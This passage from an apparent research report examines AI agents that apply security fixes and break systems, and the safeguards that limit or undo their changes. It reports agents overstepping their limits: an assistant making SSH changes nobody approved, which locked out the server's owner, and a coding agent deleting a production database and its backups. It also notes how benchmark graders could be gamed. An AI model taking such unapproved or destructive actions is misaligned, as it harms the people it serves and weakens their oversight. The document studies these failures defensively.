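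*Does Runtime Topology Context Improve LLM-Generated Kubernetes Security Patches?* (Shaikh, 2026) comes closer than any other study to counting broken functions. Shaikh built a Kubernetes cluster that imitates a healthcare organisation's systems, with 36 deployed services and 31 planted findings. He classed 25 of the findings as dependent on the running cluster, usually because a working repair needs a fact such as which other services a service calls or where it reads its password from. Four models each tried to repair every finding twice, first with a prompt containing only the finding and the service's current configuration, then with one that added facts about the cluster.

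On those 25 findings, the models produced correct repairs in 11 of 99 attempts (11.1%) without the extra facts and in 78 of 100 (78.0%) with them. On the other six findings, the models got 23 of 24 right both with and without the facts. The failed repairs without the facts mostly followed standard hardening advice and would pass the scanner's checks. Some blocked all of a service's outgoing traffic, including calls to services it depends on. Others removed every special privilege from a service that needs one to open its network port, so it would never start.

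The scoring program only read each patch and looked for the value that would keep the service working, although Shaikh describes the study as scoring each patch by its effect on the running cluster. Nobody applied the patches and checked the services afterwards, so the 88 failures can't be counted as 88 broken services. The program could also reject a patch that works but grants more access than necessary. And since Shaikh selected findings that depend on the cluster, the 11.1% is a poor guide to how often ordinary repairs would fail. The models had one answer each and no way to look anything up, so they could only guess at details such as the name of a stored password, which an agent that can run commands could find.

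Giving the models extra facts occasionally made their repairs worse. To fix one finding, they only had to add a small label to the claims-processing service. When the prompt included the identifier of the software image that was running, three of the four models changed which image the service used, which would have cut its connections to two other services. Without that identifier, all four models made the correct repair. The facts can also be incomplete. Shaikh's system detects which services call each other by monitoring traffic, for five minutes by default, so it can miss rare connections. Shaikh warns that a missing connection can lead to the same destructive repair that the system is supposed to prevent.

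A limited search found no study that deploys repaired definitions and then tests whether the service still works. Two benchmarks each cover part of this. Chauhan cites IaCGen, which deploys definitions that models write from scratch, with success rates of 54.6% to 91.6% within ten attempts. Shaikh cites MicroRemed, which tests whether models can restore faulty services, but the faults are breakdowns, not security findings. Shaikh has published the healthcare cluster and its findings, so another team could apply the models' patches to it one at a time and see which services stop.

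## Incident reports from live systems

Reports from live systems describe functions that stopped working, which most of the experiments didn't measure. But the writers are usually people who lost something or companies that were partly responsible, and they rarely publish enough detail for anyone else to check their accounts. Only one of the cases below, a lockout from a private server, involves an agent changing security settings. In another, an agent deleted a company's database while trying to fix a login problem. The outages of November 2026 may have come from hurried software patches, and nothing published so far suggests that an agent installed them.

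### An audit that changed the server

*My AI Locked Me Out of My Own Server*, from rentierdigital.xyz, is an account by the owner of a rented server. The server ran several web applications, and he managed it over SSH. He asked an AI assistant to audit the SSH configuration and the server's general performance, and it reported seven findings. He told it to turn off X11 forwarding (a feature that displays a server's graphical programs on another computer) and to stop Ollama, a program that runs language models and was using up the memory.

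By his account, the assistant did the following within thirty seconds:

- It changed `PermitRootLogin` from `yes` to `no`.
- It erased the keys that let people log in as root.
- It limited each connection to three login attempts (`MaxAuthTries 3`).
- It gave users 30 seconds to log in (`LoginGraceTime 30`).
- It added a list of users who could log in (`AllowUsers`).
- It changed the `linuxbrew` account so that nobody could log in to it.
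- It restarted the SSH server.

Neither of the fixes he had approved is on this list, though he says both were in place by the end.

Most of these are ordinary hardening measures, and the STIG rule against root logins requires the first. The lockout happened because the assistant put one line in the wrong place. In an SSH configuration file, a `Match` line starts a block of settings that apply only to certain connections, such as those of one user. The assistant put `LoginGraceTime` inside a block for one user, but SSH accepts that setting only for the whole server, so the SSH server rejected the file and wouldn't start. The owner also blames the position of `AllowUsers`, but SSH accepts that setting inside a block. There it would have applied only to a user already on the list, so it would have kept nobody out, although a check that searched the file for `AllowUsers` could still have passed.

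The owner lost all SSH access for about two hours. The web applications evidently kept running, because he used one of them, the automation program n8n, to read the faulty file, but it didn't have permission to restart SSH. His hosting company offered a virtual console, which garbled everything he typed on his French keyboard. The assistant then wrote a program that sent characters straight to the console, and used it to run a script that deleted the faulty lines, tested the file and restarted SSH. Running that test, a single command, before the first restart would have caught the error.

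That repair is the best evidence in the account, because SSH worked again once the lines were gone. The rest depends on the owner's word. He publishes no full log and doesn't name the model, though he mentions a `CLAUDE.md` file, which suggests Anthropic's Claude Code. Some details are inconsistent. He first says that n8n ran commands on the server itself, and later that it ran in a container, which normally couldn't read the server's SSH configuration. The page also advertises his newsletter about AI incidents, so he benefits from telling a good story.

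He thinks the assistant took his reply as approval to fix everything it had found, and that it then fixed all seven issues. But his own list of seven changes leaves out X11 forwarding, which was one of the seven findings. He may be right that the assistant read "audit" as "repair", but one case can't show that.

If the assistant had put every line in the right place, SSH would have restarted normally, and the owner might have taken much longer to notice that anything relying on root logins had stopped working.

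### A deleted database

In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of the car rental software company PocketOS, wrote on X that an AI agent had deleted his production database. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* covers his account and the response from Railway, his hosting company. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was supposed to be doing routine work in a test environment and had no hardening task. When a credential didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume through Railway's API. The volume held the production database, and Railway kept the backups there too. Crane said a single command deleted both in nine seconds.

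Railway later recovered the data, which Crane had first described as permanently lost. ITPro doesn't report how long PocketOS went without its database. In a blog post that ITPro quotes, Railway confirmed that the API had carried out such deletions immediately, with no way for the customer to undo them. Customers who made the same deletion on Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse it, a protection that agents using the API lacked. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

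The delay would probably have saved PocketOS, since Crane was writing about the deletion the next day. It would help less with a volume that only a quarterly job uses, because people might not notice within two days that it was missing. Crane also complained that the API hadn't asked for confirmation, but an agent confident enough to delete a volume might just confirm the deletion.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and that it hadn't checked this or read Railway's documentation. This answer isn't good evidence of why the agent acted, although Darren Guccione, the head of the security company Keeper Security, called it revealing. A language model asked to explain an earlier action writes an explanation that fits the conversation so far, including the question and the news that something has gone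 badly wrong. It may have no record of what led to the command. A log of the agent's actions could confirm that it never opened the documentation, but not that it guessed.

The credential error, like a scan finding, didn't list what else depended on the thing the agent was about to change. The deletion shows that an agent running a frontier model of the time could take a destructive step on a live system without finding out what it would affect. It doesn't show that the same agent would do so when working through a list of security settings.

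### The outages of November 2026

Failures interrupted services at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) between 12 and 17 November 2026. Republic World's *NSA Internal Network Goes Offline Amid Week Of US System Outages* quotes a statement by Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, connecting the failures with AI. Warner argued that AI was finding vulnerabilities so quickly that organisations had to patch them "often all at once", which strained systems not built for so much change. He said the evidence so far pointed that way, but "we still need to get to the bottom of these incidents".

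A patch replaces part of a program, usually to remove a flaw in its code, while hardening mostly means changing settings the program already has. A vendor can test a patch before release and send the same one to every customer, so a single mistake can spread widely, as happened with CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024, whereas an agent's change to a setting may exist on only one machine.

Warner was also talking about AI that finds flaws, not AI that applies fixes. In WVTF's *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors* (2026), he blames the outages on teams of people patching around the clock and says he doesn't believe AI agents ran amok. If he is right about the cause, the outages show what happens when AI gives people more repairs than they can test, not how often agents break things.

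The explanations from the organisations themselves, or from officials, are more varied. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* collects several of them, the NSA issued its own statement, and Radar Online's *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent Defends Bank Resilience After Outages* (2026) quotes Microsoft's president:

| Date | System | Explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
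| 12 November | Microsoft 365 | A new update interacted with a four-month-old one and a shift in network traffic |
| 13 November | FAA air traffic network | Work to replace copper wire with fibre flooded an older system with data |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 17 November | NSA's classified internal network | Scheduled routine maintenance |
| 17 November | Apple services | An internal update |

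None of these explanations mentions a security patch for a flaw that AI had found. The FAA's rewiring clearly wasn't one. The NSA's "scheduled routine maintenance" could have included urgent patches, but the phrase doesn't suggest that it did.

It isn't clear how many banks had a failure of their own. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), a Fortune article, reported that Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase all suffered outages. But in *What to know about the online banking delays affecting major US banks* (Veiga, 2026), JPMorgan's spokesperson said other banks may have had slow transactions only when dealing with Chase. According to *A Week of Failures Exposes America's Digital Fragility* (Daitzman), Wells Fargo acknowledged technical problems, while Bank of America said its own systems were running normally.

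### Who blames the patches

The claim that hurried patches caused the outages comes from several sources, but they could all go back to the same few conversations. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, relays a Washington Sun report that she had not verified. Three unnamed people told the newspaper that Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately given this explanation to members of Congress. Warner's spokesperson told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the NSA and banking outages. Warner had spoken to experts at JPMorgan, Apple and the NSA.

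In *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*, Betz (2026) reported that the bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said publicly on 24 November that real-time security patching was causing the recent banking glitches. Moynihan knows first-hand how a large bank patches its systems, but his own bank had reported no fault on 16 November, so he may have been describing failures elsewhere. Executives and officials also have a reason to prefer this explanation, because an outage caused by protecting customers looks better than one caused by carelessness.

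A more specific claim about JPMorgan is third-hand. eju.tv's *Los bancos se apresuran a blindarse por temor a una oleada* (2026) reposts a summary of a Bloomberg report by the Russian broadcaster RT. According to that summary, the bank had to withdraw a faulty update to its mainframes. If so, a change did cause the outage, but the summary doesn't establish that the update was a security patch, or that AI had found the flaw it was meant to fix.

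Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told lawmakers that these were separate outages associated with maintenance and technical changes. That is compatible with Warner's account, because if many organisations start changing their systems more often, more of them will have accidents in the same week even if no accident causes another.

The number of flaws to fix has grown. Microsoft's monthly update for October 2026 fixed about 1,400, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Stanciuc cites. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. Outages won't necessarily rise in proportion, because one update can contain many fixes that customers install together.

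Investigators hadn't published an answer by late November. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (Vicens and Anand, 2026) cites a source who said the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, would examine the JPMorgan outage in depth. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News she was fairly confident the outages came mainly from the push to fix newly revealed vulnerabilities, but also said there was "no smoking-gun explanation".

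### Was the damage avoidable?

Forlini's article includes two views of the outages. Amit Shah, who runs the company InstaLILY AI, calls them a failure of implementation. He says that an AI tool can find a vulnerability in seconds without identifying what else a fix will break, and that the person who approves the patch sees a recommendation but not the systems it affects. On this view, organisations could have prevented outages by checking what each patch would affect before applying it. His description would also fit a list of STIG findings.

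Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance considers the disruption a necessary phase. He says staff can't fully test every update because there are too many and attackers can exploit known flaws in the meantime. He compares the outages to closing a cracked bridge for repairs rather than letting it collapse, and hopes the number of flaws will peak and then fall. Daniele Tonella, chief technology officer of the Dutch bank ING, likewise says in PYMNTS's *ING Warns of Massive Acceleration in AI Attacks on Banks* (2026) that his bank always considers an intrusion a greater risk than losing a service for a few hours.

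Shah and Steinhauer disagree mainly about whether there was time to test, which depends on how soon an attacker would have used each flaw. Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck told Vicens and Anand that vendors and researchers had disclosed 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026, and that attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%. This suggests that many patches could wait for testing. But some attacks go undetected, fast patching may reduce the number of exploited flaws, and administrators can't be sure which flaws attackers will choose.

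Steinhauer's argument is weaker for most security settings. A machine that fails a rule about forwarding or root logins has often had that setting for years, and no newly published flaw has made it more dangerous. An organisation can usually wait a few more days to find out what depends on it. There are exceptions, such as a setting that exposes a database to the internet.

Analysts at the research company Forrester don't assume, as both of these views do, that security patches caused the outages. In ITPro's *Analysts dispel ‘conspiracy theories’ surrounding recent tech outages*, they call the incidents "ordinary failures inside extraordinarily complex systems", in which each new application or service adds another way for a fault to spread. Microsoft's explanation fits this account well. One of the updates involved had been in place for four months before a second update and a change in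 traffic made it a problem, so a test of the first update when it was new could easily have found nothing wrong.

### Why the cases don't give a rate

A single well-documented incident can prove that a kind of failure happens. The server lockout comes fairly close to such proof, because removing the faulty lines restored the lost function. The November outages are much weaker evidence for the link with AI, because no organisation has published the change that failed and shown that it patched a flaw found by AI.

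We can't work out how often such failures happen from the number of public reports alone, because we don't know how many jobs agents did or what share of the failures became public. If agents did N jobs, each job had a chance p of causing damage, and a share r of the damaging jobs led to a public report, then the expected number of reports is N × p × r.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, a security company that sells a product for monitoring AI agents, lists 188 cases where agents caused harm without an attacker. The count alone doesn't give a failure rate, which also depends on how many jobs the agents ran and what share of failures became public. To use invented figures, the rate would be about 0.2% if the agents ran a million jobs and one failure in ten became public, but about 19% if they ran 100,000 jobs and one failure in a hundred became public. The count also isn't specific to security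 hardening. The list is useful for finding cases to investigate, but anyone using it should go back to the original account of each case.

The share of incidents that becomes public probably differs a lot between kinds of failure. A locked server, a missing database or a blocked bank transfer is obvious within minutes, and people want to read about it. Owners may never trace a rare or delayed failure to the agent, let alone write about it. Agents that fix settings without trouble also get little attention. Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point suggested to ITPro that many more incidents like the one at PocketOS happen quietly. He may be right, but he has a commercial interest in the claim because Check Point sells protection against such incidents.

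Early reports can also get the cause wrong. In *Tech outages spark fears about cyber attacks, machine learning malware* (Sunnucks, 2026), Bri Frost of the cybersecurity company Cloud Range said that organisations usually make their first public statements before they finish investigating. Crane's first post described his backups as lost, but Railway later recovered the data.

Testers can build a test from an incident without knowing how common it is. They could set up many copies of a server like the one in the lockout, ask an agent to audit each one, approve two of its findings and record any changes it makes beyond those two. If they also knew which services should keep working, they could count the broken functions that incident reports tend to miss.

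## Testing, limiting and undoing an agent's change

Running one command before restarting SSH would have spared the owner of the rented server a two-hour lockout. Administrators take many such precautions, and an organisation can build them into the software around an agent so that they don't depend on the agent remembering them. Hardly anyone has measured how much they help an agent that hardens machines. The closest measurements come from agents that repair failing cloud services. Those agents also change live systems and can make them worse, but they start with a broken service, whereas a machine that fails a rule check usually works.

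### Before the agent starts

The easiest precaution is to keep some rules away from the agent, as SHIELDS does with its fixed filter for disk rules. Published fixes, such as the forwarding playbook that Datadog reproduces, already carry labels that a program could use for this. A filter could hold back every fix tagged "medium disruption" or "reboot required" until a person has looked at it. The warning about containers is more useful than these labels, but someone has to turn it into a condition such as "skip this rule if Docker or libvirt is installed".

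A filter catches conflicts that the rule's maintainers know about. It misses conflicts with a site's own setup, such as a backup server that logs in as root, and every rule it holds back stays unfixed until a person deals with it. Hamara and colleagues argue that the filter in SHIELDS helps, but they didn't run SHIELDS without it to measure the benefit.

The next step is to record what works before the change, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a fault found afterwards is new. In *Rebooting Microreboot*, Bindschaedler (2026) studied agents that restart parts of cloud applications. He averaged each application's error rate and response time over the 60 seconds before the agent's first action and compared later readings with that average. A minute is long enough for a web service that answers 30 requests a second, but not for a nightly backup. For hardening, the record should also list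 the running containers, the open ports, and recent logins with the machines they came from.

Bindschaedler also measured how well a program can work out dependencies from recorded traffic. On a ten-service test application whose structure he knew, the program found 94% of the true dependencies and no false ones. When it recorded only half of the requests, 46% of the connections were visible. He considers a missing dependency more dangerous than a false one, because the omission makes a change look safer than it is.

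Once testers have a list of working functions, they can try the fix on a copy of the machine. This catches malformed files and direct conflicts, as long as the copy runs the same programs and the tests use them. It misses problems with the old appliance and the backup server, because those machines don't connect to the copy.

In *SENTINEL-RL*, Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026) propose rehearsing their agents' actions on a "digital twin", a simulated copy of the whole network. The agents isolate hacked machines, and the twin is supposed to predict side effects, such as cutting off the only DNS server. They measured how fast the system loads data, raises alerts and recommends a response, and how accurately it detects attacks, but not whether the twin's predictions are right.

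A dry run is a lighter kind of rehearsal, in which a program checks a command or file without applying it. For example, the SSH test that would have prevented the lockout catches invalid files. But it would accept `PermitRootLogin no` even if a backup needs to log in as root, because the setting itself is valid.

### Restricting what the agent can do

Limiting an agent's privileges helps less than usual, because most hardening fixes need root privileges. The alternative is to pass the agent's commands through a program that blocks certain ones before they reach the machine.

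*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) limits what a group of agents can do when they diagnose and repair failures in Kubernetes. The diagnosing agents can only read. The repairing agent can't open an interactive editor, delete a namespace (a named group of resources) or join several commands on one line. The last restriction exists because a program can check a single command far more easily than an arbitrary script. The researchers found that without these limits, 10.5% of the commands from GPT-4o, the strongest model they used, would have hung and stalled the session. They did not count broken services in this figure.

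Bindschaedler doesn't let the agent write commands at all. It chooses from seven actions: restart a service, steer traffic away from it, restore the traffic, cut off an unstable dependency, limit the rate of requests, change the number of copies, or return to an earlier configuration. Each action has a type that tells a small trusted program how to recover if something goes wrong:

- The program can simply repeat a restartable action.
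- A reversible action has a known inverse. If the agent added three copies of a service, the program removes three.
- A compensatable action needs a counter-step in the plan. A plan that steers traffic away must also restore it.
- An irreversible action can't run unless a person authorises it separately.

The program also rejects any action aimed at a service outside the group affected by the fault. Bindschaedler counted an action as harmful if errors or response times became more than 10% worse than before and stayed that way for more than 30 seconds. These are the shares of incidents with harm:

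| What the agent could use | Simulation | Live test application |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any command | 77% of 100 | 90% of 30 |
| The seven actions | 24% of 100 | 0% of 30 |
| The seven actions, with a second model reviewing | 4% of 100 | 0% of 50 |

The fall from 90% to zero is the largest measured benefit of any precaution discussed here, although zero in 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to 12%. The agents ran on GPT-4, a 2023 model, and a newer model with unrestricted commands might do less harm. Thirty seconds is also too short to reveal a delayed fault.

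None of the seven actions hardens a system. Bindschaedler lets organisations add their own, each with a type, a way to undo it and a list of the resources it locks, so someone could write an action that sets a kernel value. An agent could then turn off forwarding on a container host, and the program would allow it as a reversible action. Bindschaedler warns that a reversible action can do harm before anyone reverses it. Typed actions would stop an agent from uninstalling libvirt or disabling Docker to clear the finding; scripts don't improvise this way. But they would also remove the main reason to prefer an agent to a script, which was its ability to fix a rule for which nobody has written an action.

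### One change at a time

Red Hat recommends applying fixes individually on established production machines, because a smaller change is easier to reverse by hand. If the tests run after every fix, a failure is also easier to trace, since the latest fix is the most likely cause. Each fix is applied to a machine that already has the earlier ones, so this method would also catch the pair of individually harmless fixes that together locked out both root and `ops`. However, testing for five minutes after each of a hundred fixes takes more than eight hours.

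Each edit should also be small. A program can compare the machine's configuration files before and after a fix and stop if the agent changed a file unrelated to the finding. On the rented server, this comparison would have flagged the erased keys immediately, but not a one-line edit that cuts off every container.

Chen and colleagues add a lock that lets only one agent make changes at a time. The lock doesn't cover administrators or programs such as Docker, which can still change a setting while the agent is working on it.

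Retries need a limit, and the infrastructure experiments gave a reason to stop after three. Chen and colleagues can more safely allow nine retries of up to 20 commands each because their system undoes each failed attempt before the next begins. They also found that limits can be too tight. Across four kinds of task, raising the step limit from three to ten increased GPT-4o's success rate from zero to about 54%, though going beyond 15 steps added little. A retry limit ends loops, such as an agent and Docker resetting the same value in turn, but it can't prevent damage on the first attempt.

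### Testing from outside

In one of Chen and colleagues' test problems, a service started with the wrong program inside its container. Kubernetes reported every container as healthy, but 115 of 117 requests failed. A tester who checked only whether the service was running would have approved it.

Ding, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *FDE-Bench*, counted how often this happens. They gave seven models 136 tasks that involved setting up or repairing container deployments, and tested each result in stages. These are the stages at which the 313 unsuccessful attempts first failed:

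| Stage | What the tests require | Attempts that failed here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build | The files produce working container images | 52 |
| Readiness | The services start and stay ready | 110 |
| Behaviour | Requests get correct answers, including across services, and alerts fire only when there is a fault | 97 |
| Conformance | The deployment meets written limits, such as not running as root | 54 |

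Of the 952 attempts, 790 passed the readiness check, which confirms that everything is up, but 97 of those (12%) then failed functional tests. This is the best available estimate of how often functional tests catch a failure that a readiness check misses. It comes from deployment work, so the share for hardening could be quite different. The researchers also submitted a health probe that tests nothing, and it passed the readiness check.

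The agent shouldn't control the tests. In an early version of FDE-Bench, the specifications repeated 58 of the 61 hidden values that the tests looked for, and a program that just copied the specification solved the pilot tasks. An early setup also gave processes on the agent's side access to the grader's Docker controls. For a server, the safest arrangement is to run the tests from another machine, with credentials that the agent doesn't have. These tests also connect to the server as users do, so they can reveal a broken container network.

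One of those tests should be a new login for each important client, using that client's own account and encryption settings. This catches lockouts that an open session would hide, but it misses any client that nobody listed. None of the studies measured how many lockouts it prevents.

Ding and colleagues tear down the system that the agent leaves running, rebuild it from the submitted files and test the new one, so a service that the agent started by hand earns no credit. Rebooting a server similarly exposes firewall rules that the agent never saved and SSH settings that take effect only after a restart. A reboot can also undo a fix. ATO Pathways' *Disable Kernel Parameter for IPv4 Forwarding on all IPv4 Interfaces* warns that libvirt turns forwarding back on after every reboot. The full rescan should therefore come after the reboot, and a program should compare every rule's result with its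 result from before the fix. Such comparisons found many security regressions in the infrastructure experiments but did not find broken functions.

Faults that appear late require longer monitoring. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) notes that earlier live benchmarks for repair agents present one fault at a time, and instead runs a system continuously with overlapping faults. On a server, monitoring should cover at least one cycle of every scheduled job, which means a day for a nightly backup and three months for a quarterly transfer. Few organisations will wait three months. It is often quicker to trigger the event early by running the backup now, or by filling the audit log's partition on a copy of the machine, as Métrich did.

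Tests can raise false alarms. Two of Ding and colleagues' control runs failed because the testing computer was short of memory, and passed when the computer was idle. Rolling back after a single failed test will undo good fixes on an overloaded machine, so it makes sense to repeat the test first unless the failure is severe.

### Why OpenSCAP can't take its fixes back

If a test keeps failing, somebody has to restore the old settings. OpenSCAP has no command for this because, as Red Hat explains, nothing reliably records where each change came from, and later changes may depend on earlier ones. An agent's changes have the same problems. Suppose OpenSCAP edits a login file on Monday and an administrator adds a line to it on Tuesday. Restoring the version from before Monday's edit deletes Tuesday's line. Keeping that line may not work either, if it depends on Monday's edit. `authselect` backups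 are an exception.

Red Hat suggests three workarounds (the first three rows below) but hasn't tested them extensively and doesn't officially support them. Inverse commands are the other common method:

| Method | What it restores | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Snapshot of the whole virtual machine | Everything on its disks | Loses all later work on the machine |
| Snapshot of one disk volume | Files on that volume | Leaves other volumes and the running system alone |
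| Version history of configuration files, kept by a tool such as `etckeeper` | Chosen files | Programs keep the new settings until they reload |
| Inverse command | One setting | Needs the old value, and some commands have no true inverse |

Restoring a snapshot is the most complete way to undo an agent's change, but also the most destructive. If someone takes a snapshot at 14:00, the agent applies its fix at 14:05 and a user reports a fault at 16:00, restoring the snapshot erases two hours of orders, messages and password changes. It also erases the logs that might explain the fault, unless someone copies them elsewhere first. Keeping business data on a separate disk avoids some of this loss, but the restored software may then have to read data that a newer version wrote.

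Restoring a snapshot doesn't undo anything that has happened outside the machine, such as emails customers have received or payments the bank has processed. Another server may have stopped retrying a transfer that failed while the settings were wrong. If the machine changed its password in a central directory after the snapshot was taken, the restored copy will still have the old password and will fail to authenticate.

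Inverse commands lose much less, but they are easy to get wrong. If the fix set forwarding to 0, undoing it means restoring the previous value, which may not have been 1. If the fix also ran `sysctl --system`, it may have changed unrelated settings, which resetting forwarding won't restore. Recreating a deleted account with `useradd` may give it a different user ID, so it no longer owns its old files.

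### A timer that restores the old settings

Any of these methods fails if the change has locked out the person or agent who would use it. A timer on the machine solves this problem. For an SSH change, it works as follows:

1. The agent saves the current configuration file.
2. It schedules a job that will restore the file and restart SSH in ten minutes.
3. It makes the change, runs the dry run and reloads SSH.
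4. A program on another machine opens a new SSH connection and cancels the job through it.
5. If no new connection succeeds, nobody cancels the job, and the old settings return.

Juniper's routers have a built-in version, `commit confirmed`, which restores the previous configuration after ten minutes by default unless the operator confirms the change. For SSH changes, the confirmation must come through a new connection. An agent's existing session may still work when new logins fail, so confirming from it could cancel the rollback that would restore access. The rollback job should also survive a reboot, in case the change causes one.

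On the rented server, a timer like this would have cut the lockout from two hours to ten minutes. It wouldn't have helped the forgotten backup server, because a connection from any other account would have cancelled the job. This argument for timers is based on how they work, as none of the studies here measured their effect with agents.

### Deciding when to undo

A person can judge whether a change made things worse, but an agent that works through the night needs a rule. Chen and colleagues call theirs transactional no-regression. They give every state s of the system a severity:

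μ(s) = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

Here A is the number of active alerts, V is the number of broken service guarantees, L is the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights w are positive. A complete crash has infinite severity. The agent records the state, runs up to 20 commands and measures the severity again. If the severity has not risen, the change stays. Otherwise the system undoes every command, starting with the latest.

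In the paper's example, a service begins at severity 15. The agent shuts it down to patch it, which raises severity to 24, then restarts it with a faulty image, which raises severity to 30. Since 30 is more than 15, the system undoes everything the agent did and severity returns to 15. It follows by induction that severity is never higher after a completed attempt than it was at the start. This guarantee covers only the states between attempts, so users would still have experienced severities of 24 and 30 during this one.

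The proof also depends on undo restoring the earlier state exactly. To get close to that, the software blocks any action without a known way to reverse it and replaces some destructive commands with milder ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. The researchers admit that perfect undo remains difficult when a program keeps its own data or interacts with outside systems.

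The rule lets a repair replace one alert with another of equal weight. It is stricter on a healthy machine, where severity starts at zero and any new alert triggers a rollback. That suits hardening as long as the important functions have alerts. If a backup failed without raising an alert, severity would stay at zero and the change would not be rolled back.

Undoing before retrying seems to matter a lot. On 13 repair problems with GPT-4o, the results were:

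| Method | Problems solved |
| --- | --- |
| One attempt | 2 |
| Retries that continue from the failed attempt | 3 |
| Retries after undoing the failed attempt | 9 |

But on a second set of 18 problems, the agents solved nine both with and without undo, mostly because restarting the affected containers made the simulated fault disappear. The nine out of 13 was the best result from five levels of randomness in the model's output, all tried on the same problems. The other four gave success rates between 33% and 56%. More importantly, these figures count completed repairs. Chen and colleagues say that agents without undo can leave a system worse than they found it, but they don't report how often this happened.

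### What users report about recovery

In public reports of real use, agents' recovery features seldom work fully. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, searched for public evidence about these features in 50 agent systems (38 tools in use and 12 research prototypes) and found 128 reported cases of their use in real work, counting at most one per feature in each system. The run recovered fully in 19 cases and partly in 54. Recovery failed in 45 cases, and the outcome was unclear in ten. Rollback worked fully in one of 15 cases.

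Some of the failures resemble Red Hat's warning. A user of the coding tool Aider ran its undo command on a bad edit and lost uncommitted work of their own. In another tool, Kilo Code, the revert command undid the main agent's edits but left those of its sub-agents. Logs worked better, leading to full recovery in seven of 25 cases and never failing outright, because people could read what the agent had done and repair it themselves.

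The one in 15 figure isn't a success rate, because most of these reports are complaints on GitHub, and people seldom file a complaint to say that undo worked. None of the 38 tools in use offers a way to reverse what an agent has done in someone else's system, such as cancelling an order it placed, and this finding doesn't depend on complaints. Some research prototypes can do this, but Hapuarachchi found no report of anyone relying on one in real work. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the wider field, likewise concludes that the evidence for rollback and similar safeguards comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

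### A second model as reviewer

Many designs have one model check another's plan. In Bindschaedler's simulation, adding a reviewer cut harm from 24% to 4%. His live experiments can't confirm this, because the typed actions had already reduced harm to zero before he added the reviewer. SENTINEL-RL describes a model called the critic as the last check before reversible actions in one passage, but describes a person approving every change in another. Vallabhaneni and colleagues report that the critic takes 0.07 seconds, but not how many bad actions it stops.

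A reviewer model is much less useful when it is missing the same facts as the agent. Suppose ten plans are harmful, and the reviewer catches 80% of the harmful plans it has enough information to recognise. If it has enough information to recognise all ten, it misses two. If five are harmful only because of containers that neither model knows about, it misses those five and one of the others, for a total of six. Using a different model as the reviewer may catch more reasoning errors, but that model still wouldn't know about the containers. Giving the reviewer a list of the containers and the login records would probably help more than changing the model.

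The reviewer's instructions also affect what it approves. SHIELDS's reviewer approves almost any plan that would clear the finding. An instruction to reject every change that affects networking would protect the container host, but it would also leave forwarding on across hundreds of servers that don't need it. Two models may also apply the same instructions differently. Hapuarachchi had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra grade the 50 systems separately, using the same written rules. They disagreed on 131 of 450 grades, and Astra gave the higher grade in 98 of those. This is only indirect evidence of leniency, since each model gathered its own material. An organisation can test its reviewer directly by giving it old plans with known outcomes, then counting the harmful plans it approves and the safe ones it rejects.

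When a program can test the result, it is a better grader than a model. Ding and colleagues did not use a model to grade their tasks, so an agent cannot pass by writing persuasive text in a file.

### The forwarding fix, from start to finish

Suppose a server runs a web application in Docker, and a scan reports that IP forwarding is on. The agent plans to write a zero to a configuration file and load it. Each precaution would have the following effect if the earlier ones had let the fix through:

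| Step | What happens | Does it stop the fix? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule selection | The filter finds Docker and skips the rule | Yes |
| Record of working behaviour | Another machine requests a page and gets it | No, but this becomes a test |
| Rehearsal on a copy | The same request fails | Yes |
| Restricted commands | Setting a kernel value is a permitted, reversible action | No |
| Small edit and retry limit | The agent changes one line and succeeds at once | No |
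| Rule check | It passes | No |
| New SSH login | It works | No |
| Request from another machine | It fails | Yes, after users have lost the application |
| Reboot | Docker turns forwarding on again and the application returns | No |
| Full rescan | The forwarding rule fails again | No, it only reports that the fix didn't last |

If the filter used to select rules includes the warning reproduced by ATO Pathways, it should stop the change before the agent runs any commands.

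If the filter fails, the order of the later steps matters. A tester who reboots first and then requests the page will find everything working and conclude that the fix is harmless. The request has to come before the reboot as well as after it. (With Docker's experimental nftables option, the reboot would expose the fault, because Docker would refuse to start.)

The condition for cancelling the timed job also needs to change for this fix. SSH to the host doesn't depend on forwarding, so a new login would succeed and cancel the job that would have restored the containers' network. The program on the other machine should cancel the job only after it has received the web page.

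Skipping the rule doesn't clear the finding, so until someone tailors the baseline, every scan will give the agent another chance to fix it.

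## How this compares with conventional change management

Most large organisations already have a change management process for deciding questions such as whether a container host may keep forwarding packets. They use it to assess, approve, schedule, test and record changes to their systems. An agent that fixes security findings can work within this process or bypass it.

### From request to close-out

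The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of safeguards that US federal agencies use, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. Under control CM-3, an organisation decides which kinds of change to control, reviews each proposed change of those kinds, approves or rejects it, and keeps records. Under CM-4, it analyses the possible effects on security and privacy before making the change.

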